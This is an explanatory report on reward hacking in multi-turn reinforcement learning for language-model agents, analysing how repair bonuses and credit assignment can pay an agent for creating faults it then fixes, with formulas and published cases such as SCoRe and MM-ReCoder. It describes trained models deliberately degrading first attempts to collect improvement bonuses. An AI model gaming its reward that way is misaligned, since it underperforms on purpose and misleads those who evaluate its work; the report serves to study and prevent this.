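# When reinforcement learning rewards AI agents for creating the problems they then solve

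## What does it mean for an agent to create the problem it solves?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system tries something, a scoring rule gives the outcome a number, and the training algorithm adjusts the system so that whatever it did before a high number becomes more likely. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes it as a major way of training language models that work as agents, meaning models that write and run code or call tools over many steps instead of answering once.

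In this kind of training, an agent's score often depends on fixing problems. For example, a coding agent writes a program, a test exposes a bug, and the agent's score goes up when it removes the bug. This is mostly harmless and often useful. But if the scoring rule rewards removing the bug and doesn't penalise writing it, an agent that writes the bug and then removes it can end up with more reward than one that never wrote it, and training will then favour writing the bug.

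### The vocabulary, in one example

Suppose an agent has to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. Its first version works for lists of odd length but doesn't account for the two middle values in a list of even length. Six of the ten tests pass. The agent reads the failure report, adds the missing case, and all ten pass.

The agent's *policy* is the rule that gives a probability to each thing the agent might write next, based on everything it has read so far. In a language model, the policy is the model itself, and training changes it by changing the model's weights. A *turn* is one output of the agent, after which it receives feedback and may act again. The example has two turns, the *first attempt* and the correction. An *episode*, which many researchers call a trajectory, is the whole run from the task description to the last version of the code. The *reward* is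 the number that the scoring rule gives to a turn or to the episode. If that number is the share of tests that pass, the first turn gets 0.6 and the second gets 1.0.

A turn's *return* is the total reward that training credits to it, and this can include rewards that arrive later. The *discount factor*, written γ, sets how much those later rewards count. It is a number from 0 to 1, and it multiplies a reward once for every turn that the reward lies in the future:

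return of turn t = r(t) + γ · r(t+1) + γ² · r(t+2) + …

With γ = 0, the first attempt gets only its own reward of 0.6. This report calls this *per-turn credit*. With γ = 0.5, it gets 0.6 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 1.1, so nearly half of its return comes from the correction that followed. With γ = 1, it gets 1.6. Under *whole-trajectory credit*, every turn, including the last, gets the episode's full 1.6.

Choosing between these is part of *credit assignment*, the problem of deciding which of the agent's actions a reward belongs to. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, surveyed 69 papers on credit assignment and found that it gets harder as episodes get longer. Agents now work through 10 to more than 100 turns, and in one software-engineering set-up they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). In Zhang's example, an episode fails,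 and one wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it. For an agent that breaks things and fixes them, the greater concern is a successful episode, because the wrong call gets the same credit as the work that made up for it.

### Multi-turn training, GRPO and the outer loop

In *multi-turn training*, a model learns from whole exchanges with an environment, including feedback, rather than from single answers. In *RLEF*, from Meta (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the model had up to three attempts at each competitive programming problem. After each failure it saw the results of a public set of tests, and at the end a private set decided the reward, which was +1 if every test passed and −1 otherwise, with no discounting. *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to write fast code for graphics processors and scored every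 turn separately. It first tried crediting each turn with only its own score, but this gave nothing to poor early versions that led to good later ones. It also tried giving every turn the best score in the episode, but this ignored what each turn had contributed. It settled on crediting each turn with a discounted sum of its own score and later ones, with γ = 0.4. This is reasonable, since a rough draft can lead to a good program, but it also means that a turn that introduces a fault can earn credit when a later turn repairs it.

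*Group-relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO, is a common way of using rewards to update a model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for mathematics problems. The algorithm samples a group of outputs for the same task (64 per question in that work). It then calculates each output's *advantage* by subtracting the group's average reward from the output's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A positive advantage makes the output more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, so the update depends on how an output's reward compares with the others in its group, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. In the multi-turn form that *Self-Credit* (2026) sets out, the whole episode has one advantage, which the algorithm applies to every token the model wrote.

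Suppose four episodes of the median task score 1, 1, 0 and 0. The average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If one passing episode began with the even-length bug and the other was right the first time, the tokens of the bug, the repair and the clean solution all get +1. A plain pass-or-fail reward therefore doesn't favor the bug over a clean solution. Now suppose all four episodes succeed, and the scoring rule adds 0.1 to the one that contained a bug and a repair. The scores are 1, 1, 1 and 1.1. Dividing by the small standard deviation magnifies the difference, so the buggy episode's advantage is about +1.73 and each clean solution's is about −0.58. Training now pushes the model away from code that was correct the first time.

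An *outer loop* is any training process that runs over many episodes and in which earlier behaviour shapes later tasks or data. *DeepSeekMath* contains a mild case, an iterative version of GRPO in which the model's outputs become new training data for the reward model (the separate network that scores answers), and the model then trains against the updated reward model. A coding company could build a stronger loop without much thought, by collecting the bugs in the code its agent maintains and making them the agent's next batch of repair tasks. An agent that left more bugs behind would then have more chances to earn reward later by repairing them. It is harder to say whether training could ever credit that later reward to the behaviour that left the bugs, because the algorithms above assign credit within a single episode.

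### Four cases that look alike

A *manufactured defect* is a fault that an agent causes, or allows when it could have prevented it, because repairing it later earns reward. The definition has three parts, and each of the other cases in the table lacks at least one.

| Case | In the median example | Is the fault real? | Could the agent have avoided it? | What the reward does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
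| Manufactured defect | The agent can write the even-length case, leaves it out, then adds it | Yes | Yes | Pay for the repair makes the fault more common |
| Honest error, later repaired | The agent overlooks the case and learns of it from the failed test | Yes | Not with its present skill | The repair may earn reward, but the fault would occur anyway |
| Careless first attempt | The agent submits a rough draft because only the last version counts | Yes | Yes | A bad start costs nothing and gains nothing |
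| Invented defect | The agent reports a bug in a correct function and "fixes" it | No | There is nothing to avoid | Pay goes to the report or to the apparent repair |

An invented defect is the easiest to tell apart from a manufactured one, for anyone who can check the original code. Honest errors are harder, but a developer can give the same model only one attempt and see whether the fault persists. Carelessness is the hardest because it can produce exactly the same code as a manufactured defect. Since the causes differ, though, retraining the model without rewarding repairs should make manufactured defects rarer and leave carelessness as common as before.

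In early experiments by Gehring and colleagues, the model could produce invalid code in its non-final responses. This looks like carelessness, because the reward depended only on the final version, so a broken draft was not penalized and recovering from one earned no extra reward. The researchers added a penalty of 0.2 for each response without valid code. A result in *Kevin* is more ambiguous. Of the reward formulas that Baronio and colleagues compared, the discounted sum with γ = 0.4 gave the best results over eight turns but weaker first attempts. The model may have learned to open with bolder drafts, as a good engineer might with eight tries available, or it may have learned that the first try matters little. Weak first attempts alone are therefore poor evidence that a model has learned to create defects it can then fix.

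### Why nobody has to intend it

An agent can fit the definition, including the word "because", without having a plan. Suppose that before training the model drops the even-length case in 5 episodes out of 100, for no particular reason. If those episodes score a little higher on average than the rest, the update makes everything in them a little more likely, including the omission. The next hundred episodes then contain somewhat more omissions for the algorithm to strengthen. After enough rounds the model drops the case routinely, without ever having needed to know that a scoring rule existed.

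The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* describes reward as something that "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", and denies that a trained agent will come to value reward for its own sake. In its example, a reward for picking up trash strengthens whatever routines in the network recognise trash, seek it out and put it away. By the same logic, a reward for fixing bugs strengthens whatever behaviour tends to come before a fix, which can include creating the bug.

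Training can only strengthen what the model sometimes does, so this route is unavailable if the model always writes the median function correctly. A capable model might still work out the scoring rule and introduce a defect on purpose in order to fix it. That would be more worrying, but the definition covers both cases. A developer who reads the model's written reasoning and finds no plan to break anything has therefore ruled out only the deliberate kind.

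### Where the worry comes from

The idea is older than language models. It appears in the standard AI textbook, Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* (1995), and may well be older still. Russell and Norvig suggest judging a floor-vacuuming agent by how much dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift, but warn in a footnote that a clever enough agent would bring in dirt every morning and immediately clean it up to raise its score. They add that the agent should be judged by how clean the floor is, though this is harder to measure than the weight of the dirt.

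Twenty-one years later, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) gave the example its best-known form in AI safety in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They imagine an office-cleaning robot and note that if it is rewarded for cleaning messes, "it may intentionally create work so it can earn more ...". The paper classifies this as *reward hacking*, where a solution literally satisfies the formal objective but defeats the designer's intent. It also describes a robot that is rewarded for *not seeing* messes and fails differently, by closing its eyes. Rewarding the state of the office instead of the work done on it, the obvious correction, therefore has its own weakness when the reward depends on what the robot sees.

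*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) treats reward hacking formally, as a gap between a true reward and the proxy that the designer writes down. In one of its examples, the true reward is 1 for a clean attic, 1.5 for a clean bedroom and 3 for a clean kitchen, while the proxy gives 1 for any clean room. Cleaning the attic and the bedroom scores 2 on the proxy and cleaning only the kitchen scores 1, even though the kitchen has the higher true reward (3 against 2.5). In the dirt-carrying case, the proxy is dirt removed and the true reward is a clean floor. Each load that the agent brings in and sweeps up raises the proxy but leaves the floor as it was.

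Both robots were thought experiments. The boat in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) was a trained agent, though only in the video game CoastRunners. Players are supposed to finish a race, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but still scored on average 20 percent more than human players. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) trace the failure to a *shaping reward*, which is a reward for progress along the way. Such rewards can change which behaviour is best, unless the penalty for losing ground equals the reward for regaining it.

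The boat and the messy robot are both rewarded each time an event occurs, with no limit on how often it can recur. But in the boat's case the game itself restored the targets, and the agent only learned where to wait for them. OpenAI's result is therefore good evidence that an agent will learn to use a renewable source of points when one exists, but much weaker evidence that it will learn to create one. The general tendency to exploit rewards also appears in language models. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour from across machine learning and describes models trained by reinforcement learning as "exceptionally prone" to hacking their objectives.

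Car mechanics face a similar temptation when they decide how much work a car needs and are also paid to do it. The customer often cannot tell, even afterwards, whether the car needed the work. Economists call such services credence goods.

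## When does a reward formula pay more for breaking and fixing than for getting it right?

An agent in training is scored by a written rule, so anyone can calculate the reward for each course of action. A mechanic's temptation to create repair work is hard to measure, because much of it depends on the customer and the mechanic's conscience.

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) introduced SCoRe, a method for teaching a language model to find and correct its own mistakes. The model answers a mathematics or programming problem, is told that there might be an error in its solution, and answers again. It gets the same instruction whether its first answer was right or wrong, and it sees no test results, so it has to judge for itself whether to change anything. In one example, the model has to find the remainder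 when a product is divided by 7. On its first attempt, it wrongly reduces 192 to 1. On its second, it works through the product in smaller steps and gets the correct answer, 3.

During training, a checker scores each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Call the two scores r1 and r2. SCoRe adds a repair bonus to the second turn:

bonus = α · (r2 − r1)

Here α is a fixed positive number. The bonus is +α when a wrong answer becomes right, −α when a right answer becomes wrong, and zero otherwise. Kumar and colleagues say that α should ideally be larger than 1, and they set it to 10.

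### Adding up the four outcomes

The formula is theirs, but the sums in this section are this report's own. Adding the two scores and the bonus gives

total = r1 + r2 + α(r2 − r1) = (1 − α) · r1 + (1 + α) · r2

| First answer | Second answer | Total | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 + α | 1.5 | 2 | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 − α | 0.5 | 0 | −9 |
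| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With α = 0.5, an agent earns the most by being right both times. With α = 1, an agent that starts wrong and then corrects itself earns just as much. With α = 10, correcting a wrong first answer earns 11, while being right both times earns 2. This happens because r1 is multiplied by (1 − α), which is negative when α is greater than 1, so a right first answer lowers the total for any given second answer.

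Whether the agent learns from this depends on how much of the later reward training credits to the first turn. With a discount factor γ, the first turn's return is

r1 + γ · [r2 + α(r2 − r1)]

The total reward credited to the first turn is 1 + γ for right-then-right and γ(1 + α) for wrong-then-right. The second is larger when **γα > 1**. At γ = 0.5, α has to be above 2. At γ = 0, no bonus is large enough, because none of it is credited to the first turn.

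Repairs can also fail. If an agent that starts wrong manages the repair with probability p, its expected return is γp(1 + α), since wrong-then-wrong earns nothing. Starting wrong then pays when

**γp(1 + α) > 1 + γ**

At α = 10 and γ = 1 this becomes 11p > 2, so a success rate of about 18% is enough. The table gives the success rate above which a wrong first answer earns more than a right one that the agent keeps.

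| | α = 1 | α = 3 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 | never | never | never |
| γ = 0.4 | never | 88% | 32% |
| γ = 0.8 | never | 56% | 20% |
| γ = 1 | never | 50% | 18% |

Whole-trajectory credit, the usual arrangement in multi-turn GRPO, gives the first turn the entire total, so the bottom row applies. Suppose a developer copies SCoRe's bonus into GRPO with α = 10, and in a group of four episodes, three are right twice and one is wrong and then right. The totals are 2, 2, 2 and 11. With α = 1.1 the last total would be only 2.1, but the advantages would not change, because GRPO divides by the spread of the scores. So in a group like this one, a bonus just over the threshold pushes the model as hard as a much larger one.

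Delayed credit alone doesn't make breaking and fixing more rewarding than getting it right. The discounted sum that Baronio and colleagues used for their graphics-processor code gives a faulty draft some credit for later success, but it adds no bonus for the repair. With right-or-wrong scores, a fixed number of turns, and a discount factor γ, the first turn's return is γ if only the second answer is right and 1 + γ if both are right.

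That holds only if the number of turns is fixed, though. If the scores of all turns are added up and the episode stops as soon as every test passes, a clean solution to the earlier median function task earns 1.0 in its only turn. The faulty draft gets a second turn and keeps its return of 1.6, or 1.1 at γ = 0.5. Stopping early therefore makes the faulty draft earn more than the clean solution, as a repair bonus would, even though the formula doesn't include one.

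### Why SCoRe's first answers got better

First answers improved under SCoRe with α = 10, although the table suggests that this formula would encourage bad ones. On 500 problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, the accuracy of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash rose from 52.6% to 60.0% on first answers and from 41.4% to 64.4% on second answers.

Most of the change came from the model learning to leave right answers alone. Before training, the model changed a right answer to a wrong one on 15.8% of problems when it answered a second time, and a wrong answer to a right one on 4.6%. After training, those figures were 1.4% and 5.8%. Accuracy on the second answer relative to the first therefore improved by 15.6 percentage points, with 14.4 from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers.

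The main protection was per-turn credit, which Kumar and colleagues used in all their main experiments. Those experiments therefore belong in the γ = 0 row. A wrong first answer reduced the first turn's reward by one point, and nothing in later turns could restore it.

With γ = 0, a second answer that follows a wrong first answer earns 11 if right and 0 if wrong. If the first answer was right, the second earns 1 if right and −10 if wrong. The difference is 11 in both cases, and the first answer is already fixed when the second turn begins, so on average the bonus just makes the second answer count eleven times as much.

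The *ablations*, in which the researchers removed one component at a time, fit this reading:

| Version of SCoRe, on MATH | First answer | Second answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |
| Without the repair bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 |
| Without the first training stage | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 |
| Trained on single answers only | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |

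Removing the bonus did not change first-answer accuracy and lowered second-answer accuracy by 1.8 percentage points. That difference is nine problems out of 500, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but there is no sign that the bonus harmed first answers.

The first training stage is a second possible protection. In that stage, SCoRe rewards only the second answer and penalises the model for moving its first answers away from those of the original model. The penalty uses the *KL divergence*, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. It is ten times as strong as the ordinary KL penalty in the mathematics runs and 25 times as strong in the programming runs. SCoRe adds the repair bonus only in the second stage, when it removes the strict penalty.

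Researchers disagree about what this stage is for. *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (Cho, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes the penalty as a guard against a model that degrades its first answer to inflate the improvement. Kumar and colleagues say it is meant to stop the second answer from simply copying the first. The ablation favours Kumar and colleagues' account. Without the first stage but with the bonus, first answers were right 59.2% of the time, only four fewer correct answers than with the complete method. Per-turn credit seems to have been enough to maintain their accuracy.

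The penalty may not carry over to small models. When Cho and colleagues tried it on the 1.5-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-1.5B, training collapsed and the reward fell to zero. They suspect this happened because the model revises so little. When its second answer was wrong, it was nearly identical to the first in 93% of cases, compared with 32% for Gemini. When the two answers are nearly identical, a penalty that keeps the first from changing also keeps the second from changing. Training did not collapse when they first taught the model to write two different answers.

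The published figures allow a rough estimate of what full credit (γ = 1) would have done instead of γ = 0. Suppose a model keeps a right answer with probability q and repairs a wrong one with probability p. With α = 10 and γ = 1, starting with a right answer earns an average reward of 2q − 9(1 − q), and starting with a wrong one earns 11p, so starting wrong earns more whenever q − p is less than 9/11, or about 82 percentage points.

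Before training, Gemini 1.5 Flash kept about 70% of its right answers and repaired just under 10% of its wrong ones, a gap of about 60 points. A right first answer would have been worth about −1.3 and a wrong one about +1, so full credit would have favoured wrong first answers from the start. After training, the model kept about 98% and repaired 14.5%, a gap of about 83 points, which is just enough to favour right first answers.

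In programming the gap was smaller. Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on one set of Python problems and tested it on another, HumanEval. It kept about 94% of its right answers and repaired about 32% of its wrong ones, a gap of about 62 points, so full credit would have favoured starting with a wrong answer. Under per-turn credit, its first-answer accuracy fell from 53.7% to 52.4%, a difference of two of HumanEval's 164 problems, which is too small to support a conclusion.

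These averages are a rough guide at best, because they mix easy and hard problems. The right answers come mostly from easy problems and the wrong answers mostly from hard ones, whereas a training algorithm like GRPO compares attempts at the same problem. Still, the averages suggest that crediting the first turn with the bonus would have been risky.

### The model that never corrects itself

Kumar and colleagues introduced the bonus to deal with the opposite failure. They had first tried ordinary multi-turn training that rewarded only the second answer. Both answers improved, but the gap between them did not widen as it ought to have, and the model soon stopped proposing a different answer in the second turn.

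A model can do equally well on the training problems by revising skilfully or by giving the best possible answer at once and then repeating it. The second policy is much easier for an untrained model to learn. Gemini's revisions ruined more answers than they fixed, so repeating its first answer would have raised its second-answer accuracy from 41.4% to 52.6% without any new mathematical skill.

Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers instead of learning from rewards, had the same result. In one version, some examples paired a wrong answer with a right one, and others paired two right answers. The resulting model scored 55.0% on both attempts, and its second attempt changed no answers from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

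This counts as a failure because the model still needs to correct itself on new problems, where its first answer is often wrong. Kumar and colleagues argue that only the skill of revising carries over to those problems. Revision was also a good use of computing power in their tests. With 32 answers per problem and a majority vote, accuracy rose by 7.4 points when all the answers were independent, and by 10.5 points when half were first answers and the other half were corrections of them.

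So there is a good reason to reward repairs. But when the first turn gets credit for what follows, the obvious way to break the tie between the two policies is to reward wrong-then-right more than right-then-right. This also makes it worthwhile for the agent to create a defect and then fix it.

Kumar and colleagues reported one run in which the first turn received credit for later rewards, with γ = 0.8 and α = 1. The model again learned never to correct itself. In that run γα was 0.8, below the threshold, so the first turn received 1.8 for right-then-right and 1.6 for wrong-then-right. Because the formula gave the model no reason to start wrong, the run doesn't show that a repair bonus is safe with delayed credit. A run with γ = 0.8 and α = 10 would be a much better test, because the figures would be 1.8 and 8.8.

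### Charging for damage as much as for repair

Suppose a reward formula adds b for each unit of improvement and subtracts c for each unit of deterioration. An agent that breaks something and fixes it on the next turn gains γb − c per unit, where γ is the discount factor. If there is no penalty for damage, each cycle of breaking and fixing increases the agent's total reward, and the agent can repeat it as often as the episode allows.

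Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, encountered this problem with an agent that had to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first, they rewarded the agent for moving towards the goal but didn't penalise it for moving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting reward on the part of each circle where it approached the goal and losing none on the rest.

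*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, gives a simple numerical example. Each step has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal has a reward of +100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward now gives +2 and a step back gives −1, so each pair gives +1. With no discounting and no time limit, the agent gets more reward by stepping back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. If the designer also deducts 3 for each step in the wrong direction, the pair gives −2, the same as without the bonus.

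Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe in general. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*. For a coding agent, the potential might be the share of tests that the program currently passes. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, add

F = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Their theorem is that adding F never changes which policies are optimal, whatever potentials the designer chooses.

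The proof takes a few lines. Let an episode pass through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T. The discounted sum of the added rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. The last potential drops out if the designer sets it to zero at the end of the episode. In a task that never ends, its discounted value goes to zero if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, and their ranking stays the same.

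For example, suppose γ = 0.9 and a working program has a potential of 1. Breaking the program gives a reward of −1, and fixing it a turn later gives 0.9, which is discounted to 0.81, for a total of −0.19. Leaving the program alone for the same two turns gives −0.1 and then a discounted −0.09, which also totals −0.19, so the agent gains nothing by breaking and fixing it.

The added reward matters here as a sum over the whole loop. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that single steps around a loop can still earn a positive added reward. The potential also needs to be zero at the end. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added, but no later step can subtract what the last one added.

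*Robusta* (2021) reprints the second half of the theorem in full. If an added reward does not have this form, there is some environment and original reward for which every policy that is optimal with the addition is suboptimal without it. Such a reward may still be harmless in a particular task, so the designer has to check each case, with calculations like the break-even sums for SCoRe.

### Why a symmetric bonus is still not neutral

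SCoRe's bonus seems like it should pass. It subtracts α when a revision spoils a correct answer and adds α when a revision repairs a wrong one. With γ = 1, this is exactly a difference in potential, where Φ is α times the score of the current answer.

The term −Φ(s₀) causes the problem. It is harmless in the theorem because the starting state is fixed before the agent does anything. The bonus, however, measures progress from the first answer, which the agent writes itself. The term becomes −α · r1, a penalty that the agent avoids by getting the first answer wrong. A weight-loss programme that paid clients for each kilo lost and charged them for each kilo regained would have the same flaw, since a client could eat heavily before the first weigh-in.

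The incentive to get the first answer wrong disappears if shaping starts before the agent has written anything, when its potential is zero. With γ = 1, the theorem then requires three shaping terms: α · r1 when the first answer appears, α(r2 − r1) when the second appears, and −α · r2 at the end, when the potential returns to zero. SCoRe includes only the second. With α = 10, adding the first term (a first-attempt reward) gives a total of 12 for right-then-right and 11 for wrong-then-right. Adding the last term as well gives 2 and 1, so a right first answer earns one point more in both cases.

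Per-turn credit is another way to deal with the same problem. The first turn receives none of the bonus, and the first answer really is fixed by the time the second turn starts.

The symmetry of SCoRe's bonus still limits how much an agent can gain by starting with a wrong answer and fixing it. Suppose an episode has ten turns, with α = 10 and γ = 1, and every turn earns its score plus a bonus for the change since the previous turn. An agent that is right throughout earns 10. One that starts wrong and is right from then on earns 9 for its answers and a bonus of 10, or 19 in all. Breaking the answer again doesn't help, because the agent loses the bonus before it can earn it a second time. If the formula rewarded improvements and ignored deteriorations, an agent that alternated between wrong and right would collect five bonuses and earn 55.

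A fully neutral bonus adds the same amount to every policy's return, so if skilful revision and repeating the first answer earn the same return without it, the bonus can't make revision more valuable. It may still affect which of the two training finds first. A designer who wants to change the balance has to use a bonus that isn't neutral, and it is safer to increase the reward for a good final answer than to reward a bad first one.

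### What the arithmetic leaves out

Training may never find the behaviour that earns the most reward. An algorithm can strengthen episodes that start wrong and end right only if the model produces some. Unintended mistakes usually lead to a few, but a model that has learned never to change its answer produces none. It could train indefinitely under a formula that gives a reward of 11 for wrong-then-right without ever receiving it. SCoRe was meant to fix this failure to change answers, but fixing it also removes this protection against manufactured defects.

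In Kumar and colleagues' experiment that rewarded only the second answer, the model's first answers improved too. When Cho and colleagues trained only the second turn in a comparison run, first-answer accuracy on a set of Python problems rose from 9.0% to 46.4%. Because the same weights produce both answers, what a model learns about solving problems in one turn evidently helps it in the other, which works against any incentive to give a bad first answer.

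Finally, faults may be hard to repair. The method that Cho and colleagues propose, called CoCoS, gives some idea of how much this matters. It credits both turns with the same total:

total = (r2 − r1) + w · r1

The paper uses γ for the weight w, which sets how much the first answer counts and is not a discount factor in the usual sense. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns a reward of 1, and two right answers earn w. If the model keeps its right answers, starting with a wrong one gives a higher expected reward whenever the chance of correcting it is greater than w.

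With w = 0, any chance of repair is enough for breaking and fixing to score higher than getting it right, and Cho and colleagues report that training often raised the total by lowering the first score. They call this deliberate, although a learning curve can't show intent. The exploit has also appeared in the code behind *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026), where the reward gives credit for correcting a flawed first answer. With w = 1, only the final answer counts, and the CoCoS model never learned to correct itself.

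They settled on w = 0.5. The formula still pays twice as much for wrong-then-right as for right-then-right, yet first answers did not collapse. Qwen2.5-1.5B got 45.0% of the Python problems right at the first attempt and 54.2% at the second. The break-even sum offers a likely explanation. The model was wrong at first on 55.0% of problems and repaired 11.0% of them all, so it rescued about one wrong answer in five, when it would have needed to rescue more than half. (The actual scores were the share of tests passed, so this is only approximate.)

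That one-in-five figure comes from genuine mistakes, mostly on problems the model finds hard. A fault the model could have avoided should be easier to repair, because the model can already write the correct version. A developer who measures how often a model recovers from its ordinary errors, and finds a rate safely below the threshold, may therefore underestimate how often it would repair errors it could have avoided.

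## Have trained language models actually done this?

There is some evidence that they have. In Cho and colleagues' runs, training raised the total by lowering the first score. In a better-documented case from Brown University and Amazon, a model that received a small bonus for improving its own work learned to do the work badly the first time. An experiment in mathematics produced a similar result, and researchers at Microsoft report seeing the behaviour but give no figures. Other models trained with rewards for repair did not make their first attempts worse, usually because the reward formula or the credit assignment gave them no incentive to.

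### A bonus that ruined first drafts

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MM-ReCoder*, trained a model to write Python code that reproduces a scientific chart from a picture of it. They started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters that can read images. A program runs the model's code and returns the resulting image, or an error message if the code crashed, and the model then writes a second version.

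To compare ways of training, the researchers scored each version from 0 to 1, mostly on whether it had the right chart type, layout, text and colours. They used GRPO with whole-trajectory credit, so both versions received the same total:

total = r2 + w · r1 + (b if r2 is greater than r1)

Here r1 and r2 are the scores of the two versions, w is the weight on the first, and b is a bonus that doesn't depend on the size of the improvement. (The paper writes γ for w, although it isn't a discount factor.) The table gives scores out of 100 on ChartMimic, a benchmark of charts to redraw.

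| w | b | First versions that ran | First score | Second score | Charts improved | Code repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 91.8% | 81.8 | 83.9 | 3.4% | 46.9% |
| 0 | 0.1 | 64.5% | 66.7 | 84.3 | 87.5% | 0.3% |
| 0 | 0.3 | 79.0% | 73.7 | 83.2 | 77.1% | 0.0% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 71.8% | 72.5 | 77.7 | 77.7% | 0.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 96.5% | 85.0 | 85.5 | 2.2% | 55.6% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 95.2% | 83.7 | 84.9 | 3.2% | 45.9% |
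| 1 | 0.1 | 95.5% | 84.7 | 84.2 | 1.4% | 5.1% |

With no bonus, the model repeated its first code unchanged in 46.9% of cases, and only 3.4% of charts improved. With a bonus of 0.1, 87.5% improved, but the second versions scored hardly higher than those produced without a bonus (84.3 against 83.9). The first versions were much worse, and more than a third of them did not run.

This closely fits the definition of a manufactured defect. The faults were real, and the model could probably have avoided them, because the same starting model scored 81.8 on its first versions when trained on the same data without the bonus for improvement. The comparison also rules out carelessness as the main cause. Neither run rewarded a good first version, so carelessness would have made first versions worse in both, but they got worse only in the run with the bonus.

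The bonus also made first drafts worse when they didn't crash. Among charts that ran both times, the second version scored an average of 10.1 points higher than the first with the bonus, compared with 0.2 points without it.

GRPO magnifies small differences between attempts that otherwise score alike, so a bonus of 0.1 can matter even beside a final score of about 0.84. A perfect first version can never earn the bonus, because no second version can beat it.

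A developer could easily miss the problem, because it shows up only in the scores of the first versions. The final score went up slightly, and the usual measures of self-correction looked excellent. The model with the 0.1 bonus would rank first among the seven by how much it improved its own work.

Larger bonuses also hurt the final result. When w is 0, a model that spoils its first version and then improves it earns more reward as long as the final version loses less than b. The final chart can therefore get much worse at b = 0.5 than at b = 0.1 before the model loses reward by doing this, and at b = 0.5 the final score fell to 77.7. However, first versions were worst at the smallest bonus. This may be chance, since the table gives one figure per setting and no spread across repeated runs.

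### Did the model do it on purpose?

Tang and colleagues say the bonus led the model to exploit the reward by "intentionally producing extremely poor first-turn outputs". The evidence is a pattern of scores.

The bad drafts appeared in all three runs that offered a bonus but didn't reward the first version, and in none of the other four. This is strong evidence that the bonus caused them. It supports the causal part of the definition, but it doesn't show that the model had a plan.

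The model's earlier training makes it quite plausible that the behaviour was unplanned. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers had the model imitate 7,000 two-turn examples written by a much larger model, keeping only examples in which the second version beat the first by at least 0.02. The model had therefore already practised writing a flawed chart followed by a better one. After this stage, the score for its own first versions had dropped from 79.1 to 75.2, which the researchers attributed to the examples being imperfect copies of the charts. Reinforcement learning then had plenty of episodes to strengthen in which a weak first version was followed by a better second one.

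The model writes out its reasoning before each version of the code, so that is where a plan would most likely appear. A note like "leave out the legend for now" would be strong evidence of one. The absence of such a note would prove little, because the reasoning may not match the code. Tang and colleagues found that the finished model, which trained without the bonus, often listed corrections in its reasoning that never appeared in the code.

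The evidence therefore doesn't support the word "intentionally". Whether the model acted intentionally hardly matters for designing a reward, because removing the bonus removes the behaviour either way. It matters more for predicting what the model would do in other tasks. A model that only learned a habit of writing bad first charts may do so only with charts, whereas one that understood why they were rewarded could apply the same strategy to any task with a similar reward.

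### Small faults would still have paid

Rewarding the first version as well seems to have solved the problem, although the formula still allowed the exploit. With w = 0.5, first versions scored 85.0, higher than in the run with no bonus.

Suppose the model lowers its first score by d and then repairs the fault completely. It loses w · d and gains b, so the fault pays whenever

**d < b / w**

With b = 0.1 and w = 0.5, any drop smaller than 0.2 increases the total reward. The average drop in the run with the 0.1 bonus was about 0.15 compared with the run without it. A drop of that size would still have raised the reward slightly, since the drop would have subtracted 0.075 and the bonus would have added 0.1. At w = 1, the drop must be smaller than 0.1 to increase the reward.

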